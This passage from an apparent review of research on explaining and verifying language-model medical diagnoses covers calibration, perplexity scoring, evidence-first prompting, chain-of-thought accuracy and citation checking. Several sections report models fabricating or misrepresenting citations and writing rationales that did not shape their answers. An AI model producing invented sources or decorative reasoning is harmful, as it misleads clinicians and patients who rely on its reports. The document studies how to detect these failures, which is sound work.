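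In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (2025), Gao, Myers and colleagues tested whether such probabilities can serve as probabilities of disease. They gave Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients, and asked whether each patient had sepsis, an arrhythmia or heart failure. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a patient with the disease gets a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The probabilities of the "yes" and "no" options gave an average AUC of 0.499, and percentages that the models stated in words gave 0.509. A conventional classifier trained on the same measurements did better on all three diseases.

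The option probabilities were always between 0.323 and 0.337. The odds for any two patients therefore differed by a factor of at most 1.07, so weights calculated from these odds would be close to zero for every finding. Both models are old, and their input was mostly numbers with no clinical narrative, so newer models may do better.

A probability can still predict whether an answer to an exam question is right. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) found token probabilities promising for this, while the models' stated confidence was consistently too high. But a model can assign a high probability to its answer to a textbook question and still estimate poorly how likely a disease is in a particular patient.

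Another approach works from the definition and estimates how probable the findings are under each diagnosis. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) argues that no formula gives the probability that a prompted model would generate a particular description of symptoms. The method instead uses approximate Bayesian computation, a general technique that simulates data under each hypothesis and favors the hypotheses whose simulations resemble the real data. The diagnosis is then based on the resulting probabilities, which replace the model's original answer.

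### Numbers that the model states

A user with text-only access can ask the model for a prior, a likelihood ratio for each finding and a final probability, and first check whether these numbers are consistent. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) checked this in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o with a question about which of two hospital workers, a man and a woman, was the doctor. It compared the models' stated final probabilities with those calculated by Bayes' rule from their own priors and likelihoods, and reported a mismatch like the one in people.

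Asking for Bayesian reasoning is not enough to make this check possible. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to start from the prevalence of a condition and update on the evidence, but to return only the final probabilities, so a reader of the reply can't tell whether the model reasoned this way.

Stated probabilities can also show which part of a judgment is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023) compared GPT-4 with 553 clinicians on five cases. In the pneumonia case, the reference probability was 25% to 42% before a test and 46% to 65% after a positive result, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. GPT-4's median estimates were 72% and 95%, which imply a ratio of 7.4. The clinicians' medians were 80% and 95%, which imply 4.8. GPT-4 therefore started too high and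 gave the test too much weight. The final 95% alone would not distinguish these two errors.

Numbers that are consistent and medically correct may still be unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. If a model outputs a likelihood ratio of 6 for the swelling, hiding that finding should lower the model's log-odds for the diagnosis by about 1.8. An explainer who can estimate the model's probabilities should run this test before presenting the ratio as a reason for the answer.

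### Scoring how well a diagnosis fits the case

Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model–Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, used a language model's probabilities to score diagnoses that other models had written. They took 392 case reports published in 2022, and lists of ten possible diagnoses that GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2 had produced for each case in 2023. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, read the case up to the words "The final diagnosis is", and the researchers recorded the probability of each token in the name of each diagnosis. The score is the conditional perplexity:

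perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | case, earlier tokens) )

N is the number of tokens in the name. Lower perplexity means the name is more predictable after the case description. If a name has two tokens with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4, their product is 0.04, their geometric mean is 0.2 (the square root of 0.04), and the perplexity is 1/0.2 = 5.

The median perplexity was 43.3 for correct diagnoses and 133.3 for incorrect ones. The AUC was 0.666, so a randomly chosen correct diagnosis had a lower perplexity than a randomly chosen incorrect one about two-thirds of the time.

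Ranking the diagnoses within a case is harder. The correct diagnosis scored better than the average of the incorrect ones in 88% to 91% of the lists that contained it, but a few very high perplexities inflate that average. It scored better than every incorrect diagnosis in only 24% to 25% of those lists. GPT-4 had put the correct diagnosis first in 214 of the 340 lists where it appeared, whereas sorting the same lists by perplexity would put it first in only 82.

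One weakness of perplexity is that it averages over tokens, which can favor long names. For example, a one-token diagnosis with a probability of 0.01 has a perplexity of 100. A rarer disease might have a four-token name whose first token has a probability of 0.001. The other three tokens are easy to predict once the name has begun, so each has a probability of 0.9. The full name then has a probability of only about 0.0007, but its perplexity is about 6.

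Perplexity also depends on how familiar the name of a diagnosis is. A model that used only features such as the length of the name, the frequency of its words and their overlap with the case reached an AUC of 0.639. Perplexity alone reached 0.671 in the same analysis, and combining the two gave 0.694. Hirosawa and colleagues suggest also measuring how probable each name is without the case. Subtracting that log-probability would bring the score closer to a weight of evidence by removing much of the advantage of a common name. They also caution that authors write case reports after they know the diagnosis, and that Qwen may have seen some of the reports in training.

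The score is added after GPT-4 answers. It can flag a diagnosis that fits the text poorly, but it can't show why GPT-4 listed it.

### Recognizing when the evidence is insufficient

The evidence can favor one diagnosis over all the others and still be too weak to confirm it. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a diagnosis as uncertain when the patient's notes don't meet the established criteria for it. In one of its examples, the notes point to acute liver failure but don't meet the criterion that the patient has no history of cirrhosis, so a sudden worsening of cirrhosis remains possible.

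To build the ConfiDx models, researchers collected diagnostic criteria from professional guidelines and marked the evidence for them in hospital notes. They then masked part of the evidence in half of the notes, and trained four open models with 70 billion parameters to give a diagnosis, explain it, recognize incomplete evidence and explain what was missing.

Before this training, the best of the four models scored 0.057 out of 1 for recognizing uncertainty. Afterwards, the scores ranged from 0.594 to 0.658. On diseases that were not in the training data, the average was 0.471. The models were much worse at explaining the uncertainty. Their average score for this was 0.017 before training, and their scores ranged from 0.214 to 0.245 afterwards. A user of ConfiDx would therefore get a useful warning more often than a correct explanation of what is missing.

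Larger commercial models from 2024 and early 2025 also had difficulty. Five of these models averaged 0.52 on 20 published case reports, even though the prompt included the correct diagnosis and its criteria. The researchers attribute such failures in general-purpose models to a tendency to treat a note as if it contained all the necessary evidence.

ConfiDx may be most useful alongside a clinician. On 200 cases, experts working alone beat it on all four tasks. When the experts gave ConfiDx their own diagnosis and then saw its output, they improved by 10.7% at recognizing uncertainty and 26.3% at explaining it, while their diagnoses hardly changed.

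These scores measure agreement with the criteria, not faithfulness. The masked notes could help to test faithfulness. If ConfiDx labels a diagnosis confident when given the full note but uncertain when evidence is masked, the label depends on that evidence.

### Ranking the record before prompting

In chain-of-evidence prompting, the language model extracts the evidence itself. *EviCare* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate model, trained on hospital records, to organize the evidence before it goes into the language model's prompt. The task is to predict the diagnoses that a hospital will record at a patient's next visit. The separate model lists the most likely diagnoses and ranks the patient's past ones. For each likely diagnosis that is new to the patient, the system also adds the past diagnosis that most often occurs in the same patients as the new one. The language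 model, Qwen3-8B, then makes the final prediction from this prompt.

The table shows precision among the top ten predictions as the researchers added each part, with a model named BoxLM as the separate model.

| Prompt | New diagnoses | All diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Patient history only | 2.8% | 47.0% |
| + list of likely diagnoses | 12.1% | 50.8% |
| + ranking of past diagnoses | 14.3% | 52.6% |
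| + links from past to new diagnoses | 24.4% | 51.7% |

The ranking added about two percentage points in each column. For new diagnoses, most of the gain came from the list and the links. Without the links, the system did worse on new diagnoses than BoxLM alone, which reached 16.5%.

Zhang and colleagues describe the ranking as the "marginal contribution" of each past diagnosis to the separate model's prediction, but their formula sorts past diagnoses by the model's score for each one, which estimates how likely that diagnosis is to appear again. High blood pressure could rank first because it usually persists, even if the model predicted a mood disorder because of an old epilepsy diagnosis. A leave-one-out score for each past diagnosis would come closer to measuring its contribution.

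The links have a similar limitation because they use raw counts, which favor common diseases. Suppose 50 of 500 patients with high blood pressure also have a mood disorder, compared with 10 of 20 patients with epilepsy. The system would link the mood disorder to high blood pressure, since 50 is more than 10, although the disorder is five times as common among patients with epilepsy. A likelihood ratio would avoid this by accounting for how common each past diagnosis is.

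The ranking and the links come before the answer, so they can influence it. The gains in accuracy show that the added evidence does influence answers on average, but not which item led to the prediction for a particular patient. In one example, Qwen predicted high blood pressure. Its explanation was that an earlier inflammation of the pancreas raises blood pressure through inflammation in the whole body. Counts of how often diagnoses occur together can't support that mechanism.

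## Prompting a model for its reasoning and its evidence

Prompts for a rationale differ mainly in how much they constrain the reply. The loosest ask the model to think step by step, and the strictest require it to extract the evidence first, then answer only from that evidence.

### Free chain-of-thought

*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) uses two prompts that show the basic design. Both present an exam question with four options. One asks for "just the letter", while the other includes "Let's think step by step" and asks for the letter after the reasoning.

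A model's explanation can affect its choice of answer letter only if the model writes the explanation first, because it then becomes part of the input for the answer.

Even a rationale written before the answer may have no effect on it, because the model can still compute the answer directly from the case description in the prompt. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this is likely for GPT-4o-mini. The model's accuracy on three sets of medical exam questions fell by 27 to 45 percentage points when the options appeared in a different order, although reasoning about their content should have led to the same answers. Only a test of faithfulness can show whether a particular rationale affected the answer.

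A free-form rationale can also be hard to check, because it may mix findings, guesses and general medical knowledge in one paragraph. The prompt in *MedCoast* (2026) requires 3 to 20 steps, each with one justification of about 20 to 30 words. The model must use findings to rule out options, name any missing data, and avoid assuming facts about the patient. A reader can then accept or reject each step separately. But the rules don't link each step to a particular line of the case, so a neatly written step can still rest on a finding the patient doesn't have.

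### Steps from clinical reasoning

Some prompts specify the reasoning steps. Early versions gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worked examples of differential diagnosis, Bayesian inference and other styles of clinical reasoning. GPT-4 was about as accurate when it wrote in each of these styles as it was with ordinary chain-of-thought, but two of the styles made GPT-3.5 clearly less accurate. A model can therefore write like a physician without diagnosing any better, and the style of its explanation is not evidence that it used that kind of reasoning to reach its answer.

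*MedCoT-RAG* (Wang, Khatibi and Rahmani, 2025) prompts the model to reason in four steps: identify the clinical features, explain what could cause them, compare the possible diagnoses, and combine the evidence into a decision. For the invented case, the second step might explain that a clot can travel from a leg vein to the lung. The prompt also contains five retrieved documents. The search favors texts with causal phrases such as "leads to", on the assumption that such texts are more useful for a diagnosis than texts that only share words with the question.

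The researchers tested the method on MedQA with Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.3% |
| Plain chain-of-thought | 57.8% |
| Ordinary retrieval and plain chain-of-thought | 60.6% |
| Causal retrieval and the four clinical steps | 70.1% |

The last row changes both the documents and the prompt, so the gain of 9.5 points could come from either. Wang and colleagues did not report results for the four steps with ordinary documents, or for plain chain-of-thought with the causal documents. Either test would help separate the two effects.

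Chain-of-Diagnosis trains a model to follow the steps. In *CoD, Towards an Interpretable Medical Agent using Chain of Diagnosis*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2024) trained DiagnosisGPT, a 34-billion-parameter model, on 48,020 synthetic cases. DiagnosisGPT summarizes the symptoms, retrieves a short list of candidate diseases, compares each one with the symptoms, and assigns confidences that add up to 1. If the highest confidence is above a threshold, it gives that diagnosis. Otherwise it asks about another symptom.

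To choose questions for the training cases, the researchers used entropy, a measure of how evenly the confidence is spread:

H = −Σ c_d log c_d

Here c_d is the confidence in disease d. Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.6 in embolism and 0.4 in pneumonia, which gives an entropy of 0.67. If an answer about leg swelling changed these to 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy would fall to 0.33. If an answer about fever changed them only to 0.7 and 0.3, it would fall to 0.61. The model should therefore ask about leg swelling.

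Entropy measures certainty, whether or not the diagnosis is right. An answer that moved the confidences to 0.1 for embolism and 0.9 for pneumonia would also give an entropy of 0.33. Chen and colleagues therefore had GPT-4, which wrote the training examples, redo any example in which a wrong disease reached the threshold.

The confidence visibly decides whether the model answers or asks a question. On 1,148 cases from real consultations, raising the confidence threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 increased the average number of questions from 0.7 to 1.8 and accuracy from 61.3% to 62.4%. GPT-4 reached 62.5% with 0.6 questions, so at these settings the fixed chain made the process easier to follow but not more accurate than GPT-4. There is less reason to think the written comparison of diseases is faithful, because DiagnosisGPT learned to write it from GPT-4 text that the researchers had screened for good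 outcomes, and such training rewards a convincing chain.

### Extracting the evidence first

None of these designs requires a step to come from the patient's record. Chain-of-evidence prompting adds that requirement. *Chain of Evidences and Evidence to Generate* (Parvez, 2024) replaces the usual instruction with "Generate the answer with evidence and explanation" and requires the evidence to come from the supplied text. A longer version also tells the model to think step by step.

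In one example, a football report describes a player who kicks field goals from 52 and 42 yards and misses one from 53. The model counted three successful kicks of at least 40 yards with plain chain-of-thought, but two with the evidence prompt. A similar error in a patient record would be counting a suspected clot that a scan had ruled out.

For long texts, Parvez uses two steps. The model first reads the whole text and writes an answer with its evidence. It then answers again, using the evidence in place of the text. Parvez recommends giving the model only the evidence in the second step when a long text comes with a single question. If the question has several parts, the second step should also include the original text, because a short extract may cover only some of them.

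On HotpotQA, where the relevant sentences are scattered among irrelevant documents, the two-step method raised ChatGPT's rate of exactly correct answers from 43.4% to 47.1%, and PaLM 2's from 44.5% to 46.8%. The models are older and the questions test general knowledge, so the gains may not carry over to clinical records.

*Explainable Biomedical Claim Verification with Large Language Models* (Liang and Sonntag, 2025) presents CoENLI, a biomedical prompting method for judging whether a study supports or contradicts a claim. The model interprets the claim's key terms, identifies the relevant facts in the study, and compares each part of the claim with them. It then chooses a label with the output of these steps in its prompt. The table shows F1 scores on claims about clinical trial reports and on SciFact, a set of claims about research abstracts.

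| Model and test | Label only | Chain-of-thought | CoENLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, trial reports | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SciFact | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trial reports | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SciFact | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

When GPT-4o-mini wrote the comparison and Llama only chose the label, Llama's scores rose to 0.80 and 0.90. This is good evidence that the written comparison affects the label, but it doesn't show which part of the comparison has the effect, because the text may already contain a verdict that Llama can copy.

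The comparison can also be inconsistent. One claim was that 10–20% of people with severe mental disorders in poorer countries receive no treatment, while the figure in the study was 76.3–85.4%. The model first wrote that this finding supported the claim, because it confirmed a large unmet need, and then that it contradicted the claim. The final label, "Contradict", was correct. Liang and Sonntag calculate SHAP values for the words in the comparison to show which ones led to the label. These values don't explain how the model got from the study to the comparison.

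### A two-step prompt for the invented case

The prompts below apply the two-step method to the breathless patient. The first asks only for evidence.

```
Candidate diagnoses: X. pulmonary embolism  Y. pneumonia

1. Short of breath since this morning.
2. Sharp chest pain on breathing in.
3. Swelling of one leg.
4. No fever.
5. Works as a teacher.

Give the numbers of all lines that help to tell the candidates
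apart, whichever candidate they favor. Do not give a diagnosis.
```

Suppose the model replies "2, 3, 4". A program then copies those lines into the second prompt.

```
Use only these findings:
- Sharp chest pain on breathing in.
- Swelling of one leg.
- No fever.

Candidate diagnoses: X. pulmonary embolism  Y. pneumonia

For each finding, write one sentence on which candidate it favors
and why. Name any missing information that could change the answer.
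Then give one letter.
```

A good reply might be:

> Sharp pain on breathing in occurs in both conditions and does little to separate them. Swelling of one leg favors embolism, because it can be a sign of a clot in a leg vein. The absence of fever counts against pneumonia. A scan of the lung arteries could change the answer. X

Asking the model for line numbers prevents it from altering a finding while copying it, for example by dropping the "no" from "no fever". If the model writes out quotations instead, someone has to check them against the record. Forbidding a diagnosis in the first step keeps one out of the second prompt.

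Other prompts include instructions suited to their records. Liao and colleagues tell the model to ignore earlier assessments and diagnoses from the source file, because these could reveal the answer. The heart disease prompt in *EvidenceRL* (2026) requires the model to give exact values, such as blood pressure, and to state which guideline criteria the patient meets. A reader can check "blood pressure 88/50" against the record much more easily than "signs of shock".

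### What the second step can see

Suppose the first step misses the swollen leg and returns only the chest pain and the absence of fever. If the second prompt contains only those two findings, the margin for embolism is −0.2, and the model answers "pneumonia". The answer is wrong, but a clinician who compares the listed findings with the patient can see that the swollen leg is missing.

If the second prompt also contains the full case, the margin is 2.8 and the model answers "embolism". The answer is right, but the evidence listed beside it would, on its own, have led the model to answer "pneumonia". This design doesn't guarantee that the model used the listed evidence, so the reader can't tell that an unlisted finding decided the answer.

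When the second step receives only the list of evidence, only the patient information in that list can directly affect it. In *MAGDA* (2024), for example, one agent lists findings from a medical image, and another uses the list to decide whether the patient has a particular disease.

This limit is incomplete because the first step reads the whole case, so an unlisted detail can still influence which findings it selects. If the record mentions that a colleague suspects embolism, the model might pick only the findings that fit that diagnosis. The prompt can also bias the selection. One prompt in *EHR-RAG* (2026) tells the model to assume that an outcome is positive and to consider only supporting evidence. That system uses the prompt for one of two paths, but if it were the only first step, the second step would not receive the evidence against the outcome.

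The list also shows only which findings the second step could have used. That step may ignore some of them, and its answer also depends on the model's medical knowledge and on the wording and order of the candidates. In the invented case, the list gives "no fever" the same prominence as the swollen leg, which matters far more. A deletion test can reveal such differences in importance.

Answering from evidence alone can improve accuracy if the evidence is complete. *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 1,500 questions about decisions in real pregnancies. When the prompt contained only the relevant evidence, accuracy ranged from 58.7% to 79.1%. When it contained the patient's full record up to the decision, about 30,800 tokens on average, every model's accuracy was lower, by 7.6 to 22.7 percentage points.

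However, the evidence in that test came from the process that built the questions, so it was better than what a model would extract itself. The comparison shows how much a model could gain if it extracted the evidence perfectly. A model that misses findings would gain less, and could do worse than one that reads the full record.

### What rationales do to accuracy

Asking a model for a rationale may change its answer, sometimes for the worse. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared 95 models' answers with and without chain-of-thought on 87 tasks in nine languages. The tasks included diagnosis, information extraction and summarization, using texts from health records, case reports and online consultations. Chain-of-thought lowered the average score of 82 models (86.3%). GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 on a scale of 100, and weaker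 models usually lost more. Among the 13 models that improved, the largest gain was 2.2 points.

The loss grew with the length of the rationale. For GPT-4o, it rose from roughly 5% of the score for the shortest rationales to 15% for the longest. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the trend. Harder cases tend to produce longer rationales, but scores without chain-of-thought fell much less on the same cases. The loss was smaller when the rationale included more of the medical concepts in the record. Rationales that led to wrong answers contained more numbers, units and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count.

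Part of the loss may come from the scoring. Wu and colleagues scored question answering and summaries by counting the words shared with a reference text. This score can fall when reasoning changes only the wording of a correct answer.

Chain-of-thought prompting has mixed effects on accuracy on exam questions. It raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on MedQA by 4.5 points in Wang and colleagues' tests. But Sadanandan and Behzadan found that it lowered the accuracy of MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, from 47.6% to 41.9% on 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. It corrected 512 wrong answers but made 750 right answers wrong. In one case of organophosphate poisoning, the model correctly named atropine as the antidote, then continued reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse.

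The fall may be partly an artifact of the test setup. The researchers limited replies to 256 tokens, and their scoring program took the first option letter it could match. In one of their examples, the reasoning breaks off partway through option B, and the program records the answer as A. The share of answers recorded as A rose from 45.9% to 52.3% with chain-of-thought. Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that the program failed to read an answer too rarely (2.1%) to explain the result, but a reply misread as A would not count as a failure. Repeating the test with a higher token limit would show how much of the fall is real.

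The same figures show a risk in pairing a direct answer with a separately prompted rationale. Chain-of-thought prompting changed whether the answer was right for 1,262 questions (30%), so in at least that many cases the rationale would have supported a different option from the one shown.

Another approach is to let the model decide whether to reason. In *To Reason or Not to*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had two small models first judge whether a question needed reasoning and write a rationale only if it did. Compared with writing a rationale for every question, this cut running time by 13% to 45% on four sets of questions. Accuracy changed by between −2.9 and +5.7 percentage points. The largest gain was on a set of 244 questions, and equals 14 more correct answers.

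Zhan and colleagues report no results for answering every question directly, so their comparison can't show whether the rationales helped at all. When they instead fixed the rationale length for one model, accuracy peaked at roughly 200 to 300 words. Selective reasoning saves time but leaves some answers unexplained, which may be unacceptable if a clinician needs a reason for each one.

#### Exam questions and clinical notes

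The writer of an exam question has already selected the relevant facts, and usually provides a few options with one correct answer. A clinical note may be long and contain abbreviations, copied text and conditions the patient no longer has. Many tasks on notes depend more on finding and reporting information accurately than on working out a diagnosis, and every extra sentence of reasoning is another chance to misread a number or treat a past illness as a current one. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) concludes that chain-of-thought helps with complex problems but can make models less reliable at understanding clinical text, especially models with fewer than 13 billion parameters.

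A good result on MedQA is therefore weak evidence that a prompt will work on hospital notes. Xiang and colleagues' results show how much harder the same question, with the same answer options, becomes when the model has to find the evidence in a record.

#### Reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem before replying. A chain-of-thought prompt adds a visible rationale to the reasoning such a model already does. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, whose built-in thinking users can switch on or off.

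| Built-in thinking | Score, answer only | Score, chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 33.9 | 33.3 |
| On | 40.0 | 37.1 |

Built-in thinking raised the score by 6.1 points, so reasoning itself doesn't harm performance on clinical text. The prompt lowered the score in both rows. It also lowered the scores of other reasoning models by varying amounts, with drops of 2.1 points for DeepSeek-R1, only 0.4 for one version of Qwen3-30B, and 6.6 for Qwen3-32B with thinking on.

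All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models generally lost less, so the loss may be small for current ones, but neither Wu and colleagues nor Sadanandan and Behzadan tested them. A separate problem for explaining answers is that a reasoning model may settle on its answer during its built-in thinking and only then write the rationale that the user reads, even though the rationale still comes before the final letter.

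### Testing an evidence prompt by removing it

*E-MDD* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how an explanation changes without an evidence prompt. A classifier predicts depression from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. SHAP identifies the classifier's most important internal features, and mappings link them to known EEG measures, such as power in a particular frequency band. A separate 7-billion-parameter language model then explains the prediction. The evidence prompt gives it the relevant measures and mappings and instructs it to use nothing else.

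The researchers replaced this prompt with a general-purpose one and scored the explanations by fixed rules.

| Score out of 100 | Evidence prompt | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the evidence, overall | 95.5 | 40.0 |
| – refers to the features that mattered | 79.4 | 0 |
| – traces the prediction through features to EEG measures | 95.9 | 0 |
| Compliance with the required format | 100 | 86.0 |

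With the plain prompt, the explanations gave only the predicted probability and the level of risk, but they still looked much like proper reports. A reader who judged them by their form would not notice most of what was missing.

The fall of 55.5 points doesn't measure the effect of the instructions alone, because the plain prompt also left out which internal feature went with which EEG measure. Without those mappings, the language model could hardly have scored above zero on the two items that depend on them. If the five items in the overall score count equally, these two account for about 35 of the 55.5 points.

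The format score has a similar weakness. When an explanation breaks the format rules, the full system replaces it with text from a fixed template, which helps explain the perfect score of 100. The test set had only 17 people, and no clinician rated the explanations.

Huang and colleagues call the overall score "faithfulness", but it measures only whether the text agrees with the evidence in the prompt, not whether SHAP and the mappings describe the classifier correctly. To isolate the effect of the instructions, the researchers could put the same measures and mappings in both prompts, but tell the model in only one of them to rely on this evidence.

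## Checking that the cited evidence exists and supports the claim

A rationale can cite a line in the patient's record, a guideline or a research paper. To check those citations, a reader splits the rationale into individual claims, checks its quotations against the record, confirms that its sources exist, judges whether each source supports the claim it is cited for, and looks for contrary evidence the rationale leaves out.

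### Splitting the rationale into claims

Suppose a model writes this about the invented patient: "One leg is swollen after surgery last week, and recent surgery raises the risk of a clot. There is no fever, which rules out pneumonia." These two sentences contain five claims.

| Claim | Where to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One leg is swollen | patient's record | supported |
| The patient had surgery last week | patient's record | not mentioned |
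| Recent surgery raises the risk of a clot | medical literature | supported |
| The patient has no fever | patient's record | supported |
| The absence of fever rules out pneumonia | medical literature | contradicted |

Judging either sentence as a whole would hide the error in it. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (2026) argues for checking long answers fact by fact, because answers based on retrieved documents can still contain false statements.

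The table also shows why the record and the literature need separate checks. Surgery raises the risk of a clot, but this patient has no surgery on record. The patient's lack of fever is recorded, but some people with pneumonia have no fever.

A rationale can pass both checks and still be wrong for the patient. In an example from *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a model choosing a treatment for leprosy correctly noted that the 12-year-old patient had four skin lesions, and it named a real three-drug regimen. But that regimen was for adults with the form of the disease that has six or more lesions. *When fluency outpaces provenance* therefore treats whether a source suits the case as a separate question from whether it exists and supports the claim.

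A suitable source must also be up to date. In the same example, a better-trained model counted the lesions correctly and cited a passage recommending only two of the drugs, but the World Health Organization's 2018 guidelines recommend all three drugs for both forms, with a shorter course for patients with few lesions. A reader who compared the answer only with its cited passage would not notice that the advice was out of date.

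### Checking quotations and sources

A program can search the record for the exact words of a quotation, but a match doesn't prove that the quotation is fair. If the record contains "no fever or cough", the quotation "fever or cough" will match exactly. Some programs also accept an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation, which can hide a "not" or an "unless". The program should show the reader the whole sentence around each match.

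A checker can look up a cited paper's identifier to confirm that the paper exists, then compare its title with the claim. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 4.6 to cite a PubMed identifier for every clinical claim it made about 36 scenarios involving easily confused neuromuscular diseases. It gave 577 different identifiers, of which 34 (5.9%) did not exist and 455 (78.9%) belonged to papers in unrelated fields. The other 88 (15.3%) led to papers on neuromuscular disease, which might still not support the claims. A checker who confirmed only that the identifiers existed would have accepted 94% of them.

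A database lookup is the right way to check that a reference exists. Ahmed and colleagues found that language models acting as judges rated fabricated citations as valid because they had no outside data to check them against. References listed in published papers can also be fake. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, an audit in *The Lancet* found 4,046 probable fakes among 97.1 million references. That is only about one in 24,000, but the rate rose 12-fold from 2023 through 2025.

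### Judging support and finding what is missing

A source can support a claim, contradict it or not address it. Ahmed and colleagues used these three categories to audit their own system, which supplies a model with facts that already have PubMed identifiers attached. GPT-4.1 compared 200 of the system's claims with the abstracts they cited. It classified 53% of the claims as directly supported, 46% as citing an abstract on the right topic that did not state the claim, and 1% as contradicted by the abstract. One of the two contradicted claims gave the prevalence of an antibody as 6% and cited a paper that reported 4.2%.

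The paper's summary reports 99% "claim-support agreement", but this figure counts abstracts that don't address the claim as agreement. Some of the papers with those abstracts may support the claim in their full text. GPT-4.1 both wrote the answers and judged them.

It is also common for a cited study to support only part of a claim, especially when a model overstates a result. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, two models drafted updates to a lymphoma guideline and often described modest effects as "practice-changing". The GPT drafts also took the wrong data from a study 15 times and cited 12 studies that did not exist.

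Contrary evidence is the hardest problem to detect, because every citation in the rationale may be sound. *Towards Explainable Diagnosis* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 78-year-old man who takes hydrochlorothiazide for high blood pressure and has recently become dizzy. Texts about the disease supported the explanation that poorly controlled blood pressure was reducing the blood supply to his brain. Texts about the drugs suggested that his treatment might instead be making his blood pressure fall when he stood up. The first explanation had a real supporting source, and only a search of different sources revealed the alternative. A checker can look for such alternatives by using the claim as a search query and excluding the sources the rationale already cites.

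### How often citations fail

SourceCheckup, which Kevin Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, used a language model to judge whether the web sources cited in medical answers supported the statements. Ahmed and colleagues summarize the result as 50% to 90% of answers lacking full support. Stanford HAI reports that 30% of individual statements were unsupported for GPT-4 with retrieval, the most advanced model tested. The rate for whole answers is higher because one unsupported statement is enough to fail an answer.

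Later models still have the problem. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 reached expert-level accuracy on a postgraduate orthopedic examination, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented. This happened with both right and wrong answers, so a correct answer is weak evidence that its references are real and accurately represented.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models an easier task by supplying the sources. Each model received sections of four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and was told to attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim. The models answered 222 synthetic questions. A program checked the quotations, and a language model then judged whether they supported the claims, without seeing the rest of the source. The table shows results for five of the models as percentages of all their claims.

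| Model | Has a citation | Has an exact quotation | Quotation supports the whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 33.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 24.9 |

Nearly all of Claude Opus 5's claims had at least partial support, so its low figure does not mean that most of them were false. For example, a claim might name a drug, a dose and a date for follow-up, while its quotation mentions only the drug. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of claims with full support rose to 85.1%, so most of the shortfall came from the choice of quotation. These percentages can't be compared directly with SourceCheckup's, because a short quotation is less likely than a whole web page to contain everything needed to support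 a claim.

#### Keeping the source attached

Evidence-traceable prompting is meant to make such checks easier by having the model show the source knowledge behind its answer. *A collaborative large language model for drug analysis* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it in DrugGPT, a system of three cooperating models. One decides what knowledge a question requires, another extracts it from Drugs.com, the UK National Health Service's website and PubMed, and the third writes the answer. DrugGPT also uses knowledge-consistency prompting, an instruction meant to keep the answer in line with the extracted knowledge.

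DrugGPT answered 88.2% of a set of MedQA questions correctly, compared with 83.5% for GPT-4. This higher accuracy doesn't show whether the displayed sources support the answers.

The model also needs the identifiers in its input. Ahmed and colleagues gave one version of their system largely the same source texts as plain passages without identifiers, and it produced no verifiable citations. They conclude that traceability requires their structured database, but the plain-passage version lacked both the structure and the identifiers, so adding identifiers to the passages might have been enough.

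### Benchmarks of evidence use

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find and apply the right evidence for a patient. Physicians wrote scoring criteria for 1,536 items, linked every criterion that makes a medical claim to a passage in a particular version of a source, and verified that the passage applied to the case. A model's score is the share of available points it earns, and it earns none on an item where it makes a safety-critical error.

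| Level | Items | What the model receives | Scores of the ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | a multiple-choice question about a guideline | 0.975–0.997 |
| Standardized scenarios | 852 | a clinical question and the facts needed to answer it | 0.292–0.658 |
| Real-world scenarios | 365 | a full laboratory report, with no stated problem | 0.182–0.447 |

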